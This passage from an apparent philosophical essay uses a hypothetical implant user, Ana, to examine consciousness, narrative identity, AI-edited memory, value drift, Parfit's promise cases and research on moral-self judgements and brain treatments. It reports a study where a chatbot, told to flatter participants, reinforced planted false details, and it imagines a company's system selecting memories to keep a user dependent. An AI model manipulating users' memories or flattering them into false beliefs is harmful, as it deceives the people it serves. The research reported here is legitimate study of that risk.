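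The proposed four-choice test would also be misleading. An AI system that had learned to predict Ana would nearly always choose what she chose, while a random number generator would match her only a quarter of the time. By the standard used for hemispheres, the first result would suggest one mind and the second two, but neither machine would need to have a mind to produce these results.

Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could match pictures to words and judge how things are related without being conscious. That is reasonable for living human cortex, since the left hemisphere is built in much the same way and is plainly conscious. AI systems can also match pictures to words, but this alone doesn't show that they have experiences, because they aren't so similar to something already known to be conscious.

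TJ's case does apply to Ana, because it concerns what people report, not whether the machine has experiences. TJ was sincere when she said she felt nothing in her left hand, but her words reflected only what had reached the areas that control speech. If the AI system comes to compose most of Ana's sentences, what she says about herself may likewise depend on what has reached the system, and her sister won't be able to tell how much of Ana's brain contributed to an answer like "I'm fine."

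## Memory kept and edited by machines, and a person's story of their life

If Ana's sister asks how the year has been, Ana answers with a story in which a few events are turning points and most don't appear. That story depends on what she remembers, and her implant may come to store many of her memories. Narrative identity is a person's understanding of themselves through the story they can tell of their own life. Some philosophers think people partly make themselves who they are by understanding their lives in this way. On this view, editing Ana's memories would also change who she is.

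### Schechtman's two constraints

Marya Schechtman developed an influential version of this view in *The Constitution of Selves*. She thinks a person's story is mostly implicit in how they make sense of their past and plan their future. It makes them who they are only if it meets two constraints, which Mackenzie and Poltera discuss in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (2010). The articulation constraint requires the person to be able to explain, at least piece by piece, why they act, believe and feel as they do. The reality constraint requires the story to fit the facts and change in response to contrary evidence.

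Schechtman's example for the articulation constraint is a man who is hostile to his brother without noticing it. She thinks the hostility is less a part of his identity than the feelings he can explain. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that the hostility is central to who he is, but that he lacks control over it. They seem to be right, and the case shows a weakness in the constraint. An AI system could give Ana a fluent explanation for anything she did, and she could repeat it without understanding herself any better.

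The reality constraint excludes delusions. Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, believed during psychotic episodes that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. The killings don't belong in her life story, though Mackenzie and Poltera add that it should include the fact that she has such delusions.

Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences their life as a story. He calls himself "Episodic", meaning that he remembers his past but has no sense that the self he now experiences was there. He also thinks that people who keep retelling their lives risk getting further from the truth about themselves. Mackenzie and Poltera respond by citing Saks's memoir. Saks suffered terribly in her worst periods, when she was trapped in the present and cut off from her past and her friends. They conclude that a good life requires the ability to connect one's past, present and future.

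This reply shows less than they want, because Saks had lost abilities that Strawson still has. He can plan, recall past events and keep his promises. Her suffering shows that people need to be able to connect the parts of their lives, but not that they need to care about the resulting story. Ana could be as indifferent to her past as Strawson is to his and still need to know what she promised her sister.

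### One Thursday in four versions

Richard Heersmink extends the narrative view to objects. People often remember with the help of photographs, diaries and souvenirs, so a memory can depend on a brain and an object together. In his view, if such memories make up a person's story, and the story is part of who they are, then the objects are part of the self too. This role is more personal than that of Otto's notebook, which supplied a museum's address. Facal similarly argues that memory can link a person to their past whether neurons or an AI system retrieve it, because the link depends on the role the memory plays.

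Schechtman later distinguished between accepting a past action as one's own, with all the obligations that follow, and having "empathic access" to it, which means still feeling connected to the person who acted. A recording could prove to Ana that she wept at a pupil's graduation without bringing back any of the feeling. She would know that it happened to her, but it might seem like part of someone else's life.

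Ana's system also differs from a photograph in a drawer because it can select, summarise and generate material as well as store it. Suppose that one Thursday Ana loses her temper with a pupil called Marek and apologises to him at lunch. In the afternoon an inspector praises her lesson. That evening she quarrels with her sister on the phone until they both start laughing.

Storing preserves every word of the quarrel. Without the system, both sisters might have forgotten the cruellest sentence within a month, but Ana can replay it for years. The recording is exact, but it makes the quarrel a larger part of her life than it would have been. It also omits whatever the sensors missed, such as the headache that made her short with Marek.

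When Ana asks in December what sort of year she has had, the system brings up the inspector's praise and leaves out Marek. If it favours praise when selecting from hundreds of days, she may come to see the year as a professional success in which her pupils hardly appear.

Summarising reduces the day to one sentence: "After a successful inspection, Ana argued with her sister." The sentence is true, but it leaves out the laughter and suggests that the success was connected to the argument.

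A system that generates text can also add details that no record supports. Ana asks for a page about the day in her own voice, and the system writes that she walked home thinking about Marek. Her files don't show what she was thinking about, so nothing in them contradicts the sentence. If she accepts it, it becomes part of her account of her past.

None of these versions requires a false entry in the records. The reality constraint can rule out a delusion of mass murder, but a story made of real events can satisfy it even if Ana would never have told that story.

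Ordinary AI assistants already store information about their users and select which of it to use. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved memories. Users could read the list and delete items, but the system determined what to take from the old conversations. Errors can arise before an assistant writes anything, and *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) names three kinds in its title. A stale memory, for example, might record Ana as still teaching at a school she has left.

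In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) tested AI-generated memories against the record of her own life. In 2025 she had OpenAI's models draft 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a gift book. The models received a template, two sample days and a quotation for each entry, but not her records. An AI auditor then compared the main scene in each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents. It confirmed 12 scenes, found that 19 contradicted the record, and neither confirmed nor disproved the other 335. Some inventions recurred, including children she doesn't have and a car accident in adulthood.

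Models without a person's records predictably made up scenes from her life, so a later test is more relevant to Ana. For 60 of the days, Renze gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, excerpts from the records and told it to use only what they supported. AI raters could confirm the main scene on 10 of those days, compared with none when the model worked without the excerpts. The evidence comes from one life, AI systems did nearly all the rating, and an unconfirmed scene may have happened. Still, access to the records didn't stop the model from writing scenes that the raters couldn't trace to them.

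### Whether people remember the edited version

A made-up page does more damage if Ana comes to remember it as true. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 Americans looked through 24 photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different set of images. The first group saw the original photographs again. The second saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The third saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos made from the altered ones. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

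On the 12 photographs that mattered, people who had seen the originals twice gave false answers 18.9 percent of the time. The rate was 23.7 percent for people shown videos of the originals, 31.4 percent for those shown altered photographs and 38.7 percent for those shown videos of altered photographs. The last group was also more confident in its false memories than people who had seen only the originals.

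The label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set didn't prevent false memories, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced them, because all four groups saw it. The photographs also came from other people's lives, and participants were tested within minutes. Some may have confused the two sets, which is a milder mistake than misremembering an event from their own lives, such as their wedding.

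Conversation can have a similar effect. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of which each planted a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The first group answered in a written survey, the second to a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. A control group was not asked the questions. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered.

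| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with people and reinforce their answers. When someone accepted the false detail about a car, it praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. The result therefore shows the effect of a flattering interviewer. The study had no human interviewer for comparison, so a flattering police officer might have had the same effect. The gap between the chatbot group and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week, because the control group's memories got worse. But people who had talked to the chatbot were still more confident in their false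 memories.

Neither experiment tested people's memories of their own lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention a study that did, without AI. Half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after three interviews with guided imagery and a fake childhood photograph. An assistant that Ana trusts could combine altered pictures with encouraging conversation for years, but these experiments can't show how much that would change her memories of her past.

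### Stimulating the hippocampus

An implant can also affect a memory while the brain is still forming it. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events. Researchers have tried to assist it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there to help doctors find the source of their seizures.

In the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. The researchers first recorded both areas while a patient memorised pictures, and built a model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's. On a later day, they sent the predicted pattern into CA1 as weak electrical pulses for four seconds, starting when a new picture appeared. At least 15 minutes later, with the stimulation off, the patient had to recognise that picture among others.

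*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2018) reported that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 percent over baseline in a pilot study of only eight patients. Researchers still have to establish how general the effect is, according to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) compared this method, in a larger group, with a simpler one that uses a fixed code, a pattern linked to a whole category of pictures, such as animals or tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the results of a control that tested whether any stimulation would work as well. The control used random patterns for the live prediction and the code for a different category for the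 fixed code.

| Method and patients | No stimulation | Intended pattern | Wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live prediction, impaired memory (5) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Live prediction, normal memory (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Fixed code, impaired memory (9) | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Fixed code, normal memory (10) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

The five patients in the first row improved by 18 percentage points, or about a third of their original score. Random pulses made the same patients worse, which suggests that the pattern of the pulses matters, not just the electricity. But the groups are very small, and the fixed-code figures leave out pictures of buildings, for which stimulation had always lowered scores.

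*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) included the buildings and examined the fixed codes category by category in 14 patients. Of 67 combinations of patient and category, nine improved significantly and five got worse. With the wrong category's code, seven improved and nine got worse. Each combination typically included only six or seven trials with the right code, so the study had roughly a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect. These results are weak evidence that anyone can yet strengthen a chosen kind of memory, though most of the improvements came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

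The researchers' hopes for the method matter more for Ana's story. They suggest that a future device could selectively strengthen the more valuable or urgent memories, such as a child's name or whether the stove is still on. It would select among Ana's experiences before she had a memory of them. By contrast, the system in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* stimulates a different region whenever a person's brain activity shows that they are memorising poorly, whatever they are trying to remember.

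These implants help the brain form its own memories. They don't hold a record of someone's life or play one back. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that patterns from one rat improved another's performance on a memory task. Doing better at a task both rats could perform is different from remembering something that had happened only to the donor.

### When someone else does the choosing

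A sceptic could say that none of this is new, because human memory already edits the past. Critics quoted in IAI's *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves* point out that life stories are selective and interpretive, and often reshape events to suit the plot. Mackenzie and Poltera accept that what people remember depends on their present purposes, what has happened since, and how they now see themselves. In the robbery experiment, false memories nearly doubled in a week among people who were never asked the misleading questions. An exact recording could correct such errors, and without a recording, Ana's disease may leave her with no memory of the day at all.

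This objection defeats the idea that a machine would spoil memories that were accurate before. But when Ana's brain reshapes her memory of an event, her own concerns influence the result. A company's system might select memories that keep her using it or make her easy to advise, and those purposes could shape her story without ever becoming hers. Parents who put together a family album also choose what their children will remember, but the children can usually ask an aunt what really happened. If the same system keeps Ana's records, chooses among them and helps her describe them to other people, she loses much of her ability to check one account against another.

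Keeping unedited originals would restore part of that check. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a camera filter that removes bystanders from a photograph and keeps no original, so that a witness later remembers the scene without them. With the original, someone could discover the mistake. But originals wouldn't help much with selection, because Ana won't replay a whole year to find out what the system left out. Letting her replay a few days chosen at random would help more, since a random choice isn't shaped by anyone's purposes.

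Ana also needs to know where a memory came from. Psychologists call this "source monitoring", which means keeping track of whether you saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that relying heavily on AI could weaken this ability. A provenance record would label each item as a recording, a summary or an invention. The photograph experiment suggests that a vague label isn't enough, so the label should specify what has changed. Labelling would be harder for a memory that an implant delivers silently, because the year Ana moved house simply comes to her, as if she had remembered it herself.

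Letting Ana make the selection herself would deal most directly with the worry about other people's purposes. She might choose to soften a terrible memory, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI-edited images could help people with trauma. But they also expect that people who edit their own pictures may eventually forget having done so, so Ana's choice would protect her only if she could later find out what she had changed. She would also still be choosing from what the system showed her.

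These safeguards work for records, which people can keep, label and look up. They would do much less for a device that strengthened some memories as they formed. If it helped Ana remember the inspector's praise but let her apology to Marek fade, she would have no original from which to restore the lost memory. Her control over that part of her story would depend on who had set the device's priorities before Thursday.

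## What it is to keep one's values

Anyone who set the device's priorities for Ana would have to know what she values, and they couldn't learn that just by watching her. She smokes on the way to school, though she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. She puts the chairs in rows every morning because she always has. She sets homework every night because she believes it helps children learn to read. Her craving, habit and belief aren't values, because her values are what she would use to judge them.

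The craving is a desire, which she judges by her concern for her health and would happily lose. Putting the chairs in rows is a habit. If a caretaker started putting them in a circle, she might grumble for a week and then forget about it. Her view of homework is a belief, so a good trial could show that it is false. She would use her concern for her pupils to decide about the chairs and the homework. No trial could show that this concern was false, though she might come to think it misguided.

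In practice these are hard to separate. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is stored in one slot in its software. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that the slot still held the same goal. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, feelings and ways of thinking. If so, surgeons can't protect Ana's values by avoiding one part of her brain.

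### Three ways a value can seem to change

Suppose Ana stops setting homework because she reads convincing evidence that it doesn't help young children. Her values haven't changed, but the new fact has changed what they require her to do. A device that kept her setting homework to protect her values would make her worse at acting on them.

Reflection can change the value itself. For years Ana has valued obedience in the classroom for its own sake. Then a colleague keeps asking her why, she notices that her quietest pupils are frightened, and she decides that obedience matters only when it helps children learn. She could explain this change, and she could have resisted it if the reasons had seemed weak.

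Other changes bypass reflection. A technician adjusts Ana's implant, and within a week she no longer cares how her pupils are doing. She hasn't learnt anything new or reconsidered her values. This is value drift, a change in values that the person didn't reach by their own reflection and wouldn't have approved beforehand.

A change in values that bypasses reflection isn't always harmful. Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home towns and families largely because they grew up with them, and would have become attached to others if they had grown up elsewhere. Many changes also involve reflection only in part. When the system's suggestions shift Ana's concern over ten years from her pupils to her professional standing, she may think about every suggestion, but the system selects what she thinks about. To classify a case like this, she needs some test of which changes are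 acceptable.

### Approval before, approval after, and a sound process

Whether the earlier self would approve of a change in advance is an imperfect test of whether a person has kept their values. A young man whose parents taught him to despise his neighbours' religion would refuse any change that made him respect it. If he came to respect it after twenty years of living beside them, few people would say that someone should have protected him from this. Advance approval can also be too easy to get. A recruit to a cult may gladly agree to become whatever the leader makes of him.

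Asking whether a person approves of a change afterwards gives the right answer about the neighbour, but it fails if a device makes Ana indifferent to her pupils and also makes her pleased about the change. Carlsmith observes that anyone who could brainwash him into living for paperclips could probably make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Ignoring every approval that the change helped to produce would be too strict, however. It would exclude the neighbour's approval too, because his new respect shapes his view of how he acquired it.

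The remaining test concerns how the person's values change. Perhaps a change is acceptable if the person was well informed, had time to think, and responded to reasons without being deceived. This test rules out the device. But Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. He considers himself an altruist and learns that it would work on him too. He would see reading it as submitting to brainwashing beforehand, but would say afterwards that it had opened his eyes.

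If a speaker convinced him that two plus two is five, he could check the result against arithmetic. He sees no similar check for values, because on the view he is examining, there are no facts about value independent of what people care about. He considers a test that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked with any message. But this test would count against attachment to a home town, and it wouldn't rule out the novel, which persuades through its content.

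Requiring a change to pass all three tests would stop the device but would also have kept the neighbour bigoted. The process seems to matter most, because a person's approval before or after the change means little if they were ignorant or someone had tampered with their judgement. Advance approval also matters because it affects whether anyone else may make the change.

### What a wiser Ana would want

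A natural fix is to ask what Ana would approve if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through. On a popular view called idealising subjectivism, what is valuable for Ana depends on what this idealised Ana would value. The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, someone may feel passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would drop it if she realised this.

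Carlsmith argues that there may be no single idealised version of a person. Two equally well-informed versions of Ana might end up with different values because they read the same books in a different order. Even with full information, Ana would need a method of reflection to decide how to weigh two things she cares about when they conflict, and different methods may give different answers.

He considers three ways to choose the method. The first is to choose on neutral grounds, but a preference for, say, calm over passionate reflection already favours some values. The second is to base the choice on Ana's present attitudes, but she may be as torn about methods as about values, and this would put her present opinion of methods beyond criticism. The third is to base it on her idealised attitudes, but that is circular, and a great many methods would produce an Ana who approved of them.

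To show how strange an idealised self might be, Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't understand. It tells him the result is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. He could create either that world or one full of happy puppies. He can't tell whether the larger mind has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that the question has an answer.

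Carlsmith allows that the idealised versions might still agree. Even if they don't, hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so some changes would be mistakes under almost any method of idealisation. That may be enough to condemn a device that made Ana indifferent to suffering children, but not to settle whether she should care more about teaching or music. Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing. An AI system meant to act on Ana's "true" values would have to make some of those choices for her.

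Philosophers who believe in independent facts about value will reject his starting point, but they would still have to explain how Ana could tell whether a device had brought her closer to those facts.

### The Russian's promise

If someone does lose their values, other people have to decide what they still owe that person. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that commitments can weaken as the psychological links across a life weaken. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he tests this idea by returning to the Russian nobleman who disowns his future self. The nobleman is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Because his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and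 tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes and then begs for one. But the older Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can regard herself as still bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit finds this plausible. On this view, she is loyal to the young man she married, who, like a dead man, can no longer release her from the promise.

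LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* notes that Parfit is claiming only that one life contains an earlier and a later self, not that there are literally two people.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same reasoning defeats the young man's plan. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, and the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife is also twenty years older, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Since marriage vows end at death, she may even be a widow, who can't consent as his wife. If the links between the earlier and later selves have only weakened, the husband keeps some power to release her and she keeps some duty to refuse, and Beck sees no way to tell which prevails.

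Parfit can partly answer the objection about the wife. In discussing punishment, he treats changes of character as more relevant than lost memories, and her ideals haven't changed. The objection about the inheritance is harder to answer. If the older man is different enough to lose his power to release her from the promise, he also seems different enough to keep his land.

Advance directives, in which patients give instructions for their future medical care, raise a similar problem. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* includes the point that if directives don't apply to patients who are "no longer themselves", they never apply. In *Do You Remember Who You Are*, Gligorov and Langston (2021) suggest that doctors should judge whether the patient is still similar enough to the person who wrote the directive, but doctors would still have to know which similarities count.

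Suppose Ana makes her sister promise to have the implant's suggestions switched off if Ana ever stops caring about her pupils, even if Ana objects then. If Ana does stop caring, her sister can treat her as the same person who received the promise and ask how she lost the concern. If years of teaching wore it away, the sister is in the same position as the Russian's wife. If the implant removed it, Ana's objection may come from the fault she wanted her sister to guard against, and it deserves less weight, like the smoker's begging.

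### When relatives no longer recognise someone

Like the Russian's wife, many people think that a man who loses his old ideals is no longer the man they knew. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on what people take to be essential to a person. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, who had a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim, with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 if he lost nothing, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 if he lost either his desires or the memories of his own life. It was 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience, the only loss that took the average past neutral.

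In another experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone by removing a single trait, from 0 percent (the same person) to 100 percent (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality traits 52, desires and preferences 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Wanting to be a doctor counted as a preference and scored only 36, though for some people it is a central value. The results therefore mostly concern widely shared moral standards, and they don't show whether Ana would seem like someone else if she came to care more about her standing than about her pupils.

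Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then moved from invented cases to real illness. They surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses of patients, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint while largely sparing memory. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The table gives the average answers.

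| Question (scale) | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How impaired is daily functioning? (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

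The researchers combined the first four questions and compared the average scores for each disease. The averages differed by 1.54 standard deviations between frontotemporal dementia and ALS, 1.05 between Alzheimer's disease and ALS, and 0.45 between the two dementias. The first two differences are large by the usual conventions. Overall severity doesn't explain them, because the three groups had similar trouble with daily life.

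In a statistical model comparing possible causes, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Language loss had a coefficient of 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect, even among the Alzheimer's patients.

The main weakness is that one relative supplied all of a patient's ratings in one sitting. A wife whose marriage has suffered might describe her husband as both less kind and less himself. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model in which the damaged relationship caused the perceived change of identity. They found weaker links than in their own model, but a single survey can't establish which came first. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia also answered, on average, almost exactly in the middle of the scale about "the same person underneath", so they didn't generally say that the person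 had gone.

### Changes for the worse

Phineas Gage was a responsible young man until 1848, when an iron rod shot through his skull. He became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". The philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people versions of this story that differed only in whether Gage changed for the worse or for the better. He then asked them to place their own view between those of two characters: Art, who thinks the man after the accident is still Phineas, though different in some respects, and Bart, who disagrees. Tobia worded the question this way so that people would judge numerical identity (whether the man is still the same person) rather than similarity.

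People were more inclined to think that identity had been broken when the change was for the worse. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* concludes that the direction of a change affects these judgements as well as its size. Tobia suspected that the Russian's story gains some of its force because readers may see the loss of the young man's ideals as a decline. To test this, he wrote a version in which the young man starts out with anti-socialist ideals.

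Moral improvements can also make someone seem different. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes research in which moral changes, for better or worse, made people seem less like themselves than memory loss did. In the pill experiment, removing psychopathy scored higher (74 percent) than removing empathy (64 percent).

These studies show how people judge identity, which is all that Strohminger and Nichols set out to investigate in 2014. The questions to relatives even presuppose that there is one patient who has changed. On the main theories of identity, whether someone survives a change doesn't depend on whether the change is for the better. The same organism or brain can last whether the person improves or gets worse, and becoming kinder can break as many psychological links as becoming crueler.

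The judgements may reflect a belief that people are good deep down. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite research in which adults described another person's "true self" as morally good. On that assumption, a man moves away from his true self if he turns cruel and closer to it if he turns kind. The judgements also depend on who is judging. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people with more psychopathic traits give moral change less extra weight, or none. But whether Gage survived can't depend on the character of the person asked.

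The findings still matter to philosophers, who often defend theories of identity by appealing to what people feel about brain transplants and similar cases. If moral approval influences these feelings, they are weaker evidence for those theories than they seemed.

Gligorov and Langston also conclude that patients with frontotemporal dementia are more likely than Alzheimer's patients to lose their own sense of self. The survey doesn't establish this, because relatives answered it. Patients with frontotemporal dementia often have little insight into how they have changed, so they may feel entirely themselves. If an implant damaged Ana's concern for others, her sister might likewise notice the change before Ana did.

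### Losing the person or losing the values

Identity and values can be kept or lost separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Same values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | Ana while her implant only answers questions | The Russian in middle age |
| Different person | Ana's scanned duplicate | The replica of Garbo that ends Parfit's series of operations |

People disagree about whether it is worse to lose the person or the values. Someone who believes that survival is a deep further fact will usually say that losing the person is worse, since a duplicate's devotion to Ana's pupils wouldn't give Ana another day of life. Williams's prisoner suggests the same answer, because he still fears the pain he will feel after the surgeon has changed his character. The young Russian would probably say that losing the values is worse, and might prefer that a stranger who shared his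 ideals inherit the estates. Parfit thinks a duplicate could preserve nearly everything that matters, while a living person whose character had been transformed might preserve much less.

The answer also depends on who bears the loss. Ana's pupils would be better off with the duplicate than with an Ana who no longer cared about them. Her sister might still want Ana. The survey of relatives doesn't show otherwise, because it found that relationships suffered when patients changed morally, but nobody asked the spouses whether they would accept a kinder replacement.

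## Evidence that altered cognition changes values

Frontotemporal dementia can erode a person's concern for others, so what people care about evidently depends on the condition of their brains. Ana's implant could affect her values in three ways. It could change how her brain works, as drugs and electrodes already do for some patients. It could change the information her brain receives, by showing her some ideas and not others. Or it could do some of her judging and deciding for her. Researchers have studied mild versions of each, but they mostly measured behaviour or stated opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

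### Drugs that imitate dopamine

Brain cells use dopamine to send signals involved in both movement and reward. Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that make it. Doctors often treat the disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, looked for these four problems in 3,090 patients. The people who assessed the patients didn't know which drugs they took. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose patients at random during visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and a manufacturer supported the study. MDedge reported these results from a conference:

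| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |

Among patients on an agonist, 17% had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 7% of the others. The agonist group's odds of having a disorder, meaning the share with one divided by the share without, were 2.72 times as high. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they gave a disorder to about one in ten of the patients who took them.

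The study saw each patient only once, so it can't show that the drugs came before the disorders. Patients who take agonists might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as age. Two later studies make it more likely that the drugs are responsible. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a study of 613 Spanish patients, the risk rose with the dose. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found such disorders in 15.4 percent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of 217 others in Luxembourg. They also followed 156 patients for two years, and the disorders became more common among those on agonists. Age at diagnosis made little difference. But the Spanish patients with these problems were also more likely to have had them before, or to have been impulsive before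 the disease, so in some people the drug may have strengthened an existing inclination.

The changes may largely reverse when patients stop taking the drug. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists than in people still taking them. If patients tend to stop because of such behaviour, it should be more common among those who have stopped, unless it fades afterward. However, the survey compared different people rather than following patients as they stopped.

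All these studies counted behaviours, not values. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it has acquired a new desire, much like Ana's craving for cigarettes, but he still judges it by his old values. Another man might come to think that the casino is the best part of his week and that his wife is tiresome for objecting. His values may have changed too, but each man would appear in the table as one case of gambling.

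### Electrodes and personality

Deep brain stimulation, often used to treat Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives say the patient became more impulsive, irritable, selfish, emotional or withdrawn after the treatment began. One relative said that a patient now wept as soon as a film became emotional. Some of the changes disappeared after a few months, while others remained.

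Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, think philosophers have written far more about cases like these than the data justify. After reviewing more than 1,535 articles, they argued that the idea that deep brain stimulation changes people's personality, identity and autonomy had become "an unchallenged narrative". The dispute matters to patients, who might delay or refuse a useful operation for fear of a personality change that the evidence doesn't support. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that the review had raised important questions, but thought it had weakened the case for personality changes without refuting it.

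The existing measurements conflict. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a study by Houeto and colleagues in which personality traits improved in 35 percent of patients and worsened in another 35 percent. Another study by the same group, using a different personality test, found no change in traits. A different team found more apathy and disinhibition, but its sample wasn't representative. These results are hard to interpret partly because Parkinson's disease can itself cause depression, anxiety, apathy and personality changes, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out, and so can the drugs that treat it. A researcher who tests patients before and after surgery, with no comparison group, could easily mistake an effect of the disease for an effect of the electrodes.

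It can also be unclear what counts as a change. *Becoming more oneself?* presents the experiences of 18 patients who received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and discusses the difficulty of defining personality change in people with a psychiatric illness. Suppose a woman used to spend four hours a day washing her hands and now spends ten minutes. Her days have changed, but if she always thought the washing was pointless, she is now freer to live by values she already had.

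Gilbert and his colleagues seem to be right that nobody should tell patients to expect a new personality. The evidence is too poor to establish how often such changes happen or to rule them out. Most of the reported changes are also in temperament rather than values. Someone can cry easily or lose their temper quickly and still care about the same things. Becoming more selfish is closer to a change in values, but a relative who reports it may only be seeing the bad mood of someone recovering from brain surgery.

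### Magnetic pulses and moral judgement

The most direct attempt to alter moral thinking used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head disrupts activity in the brain tissue beneath it. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) aimed the coil at the right temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out what others believe and intend. In the first experiment, eight people received pulses for 25 minutes and then rated actions in stories from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In the second, twelve people received half-second bursts while making their judgements.

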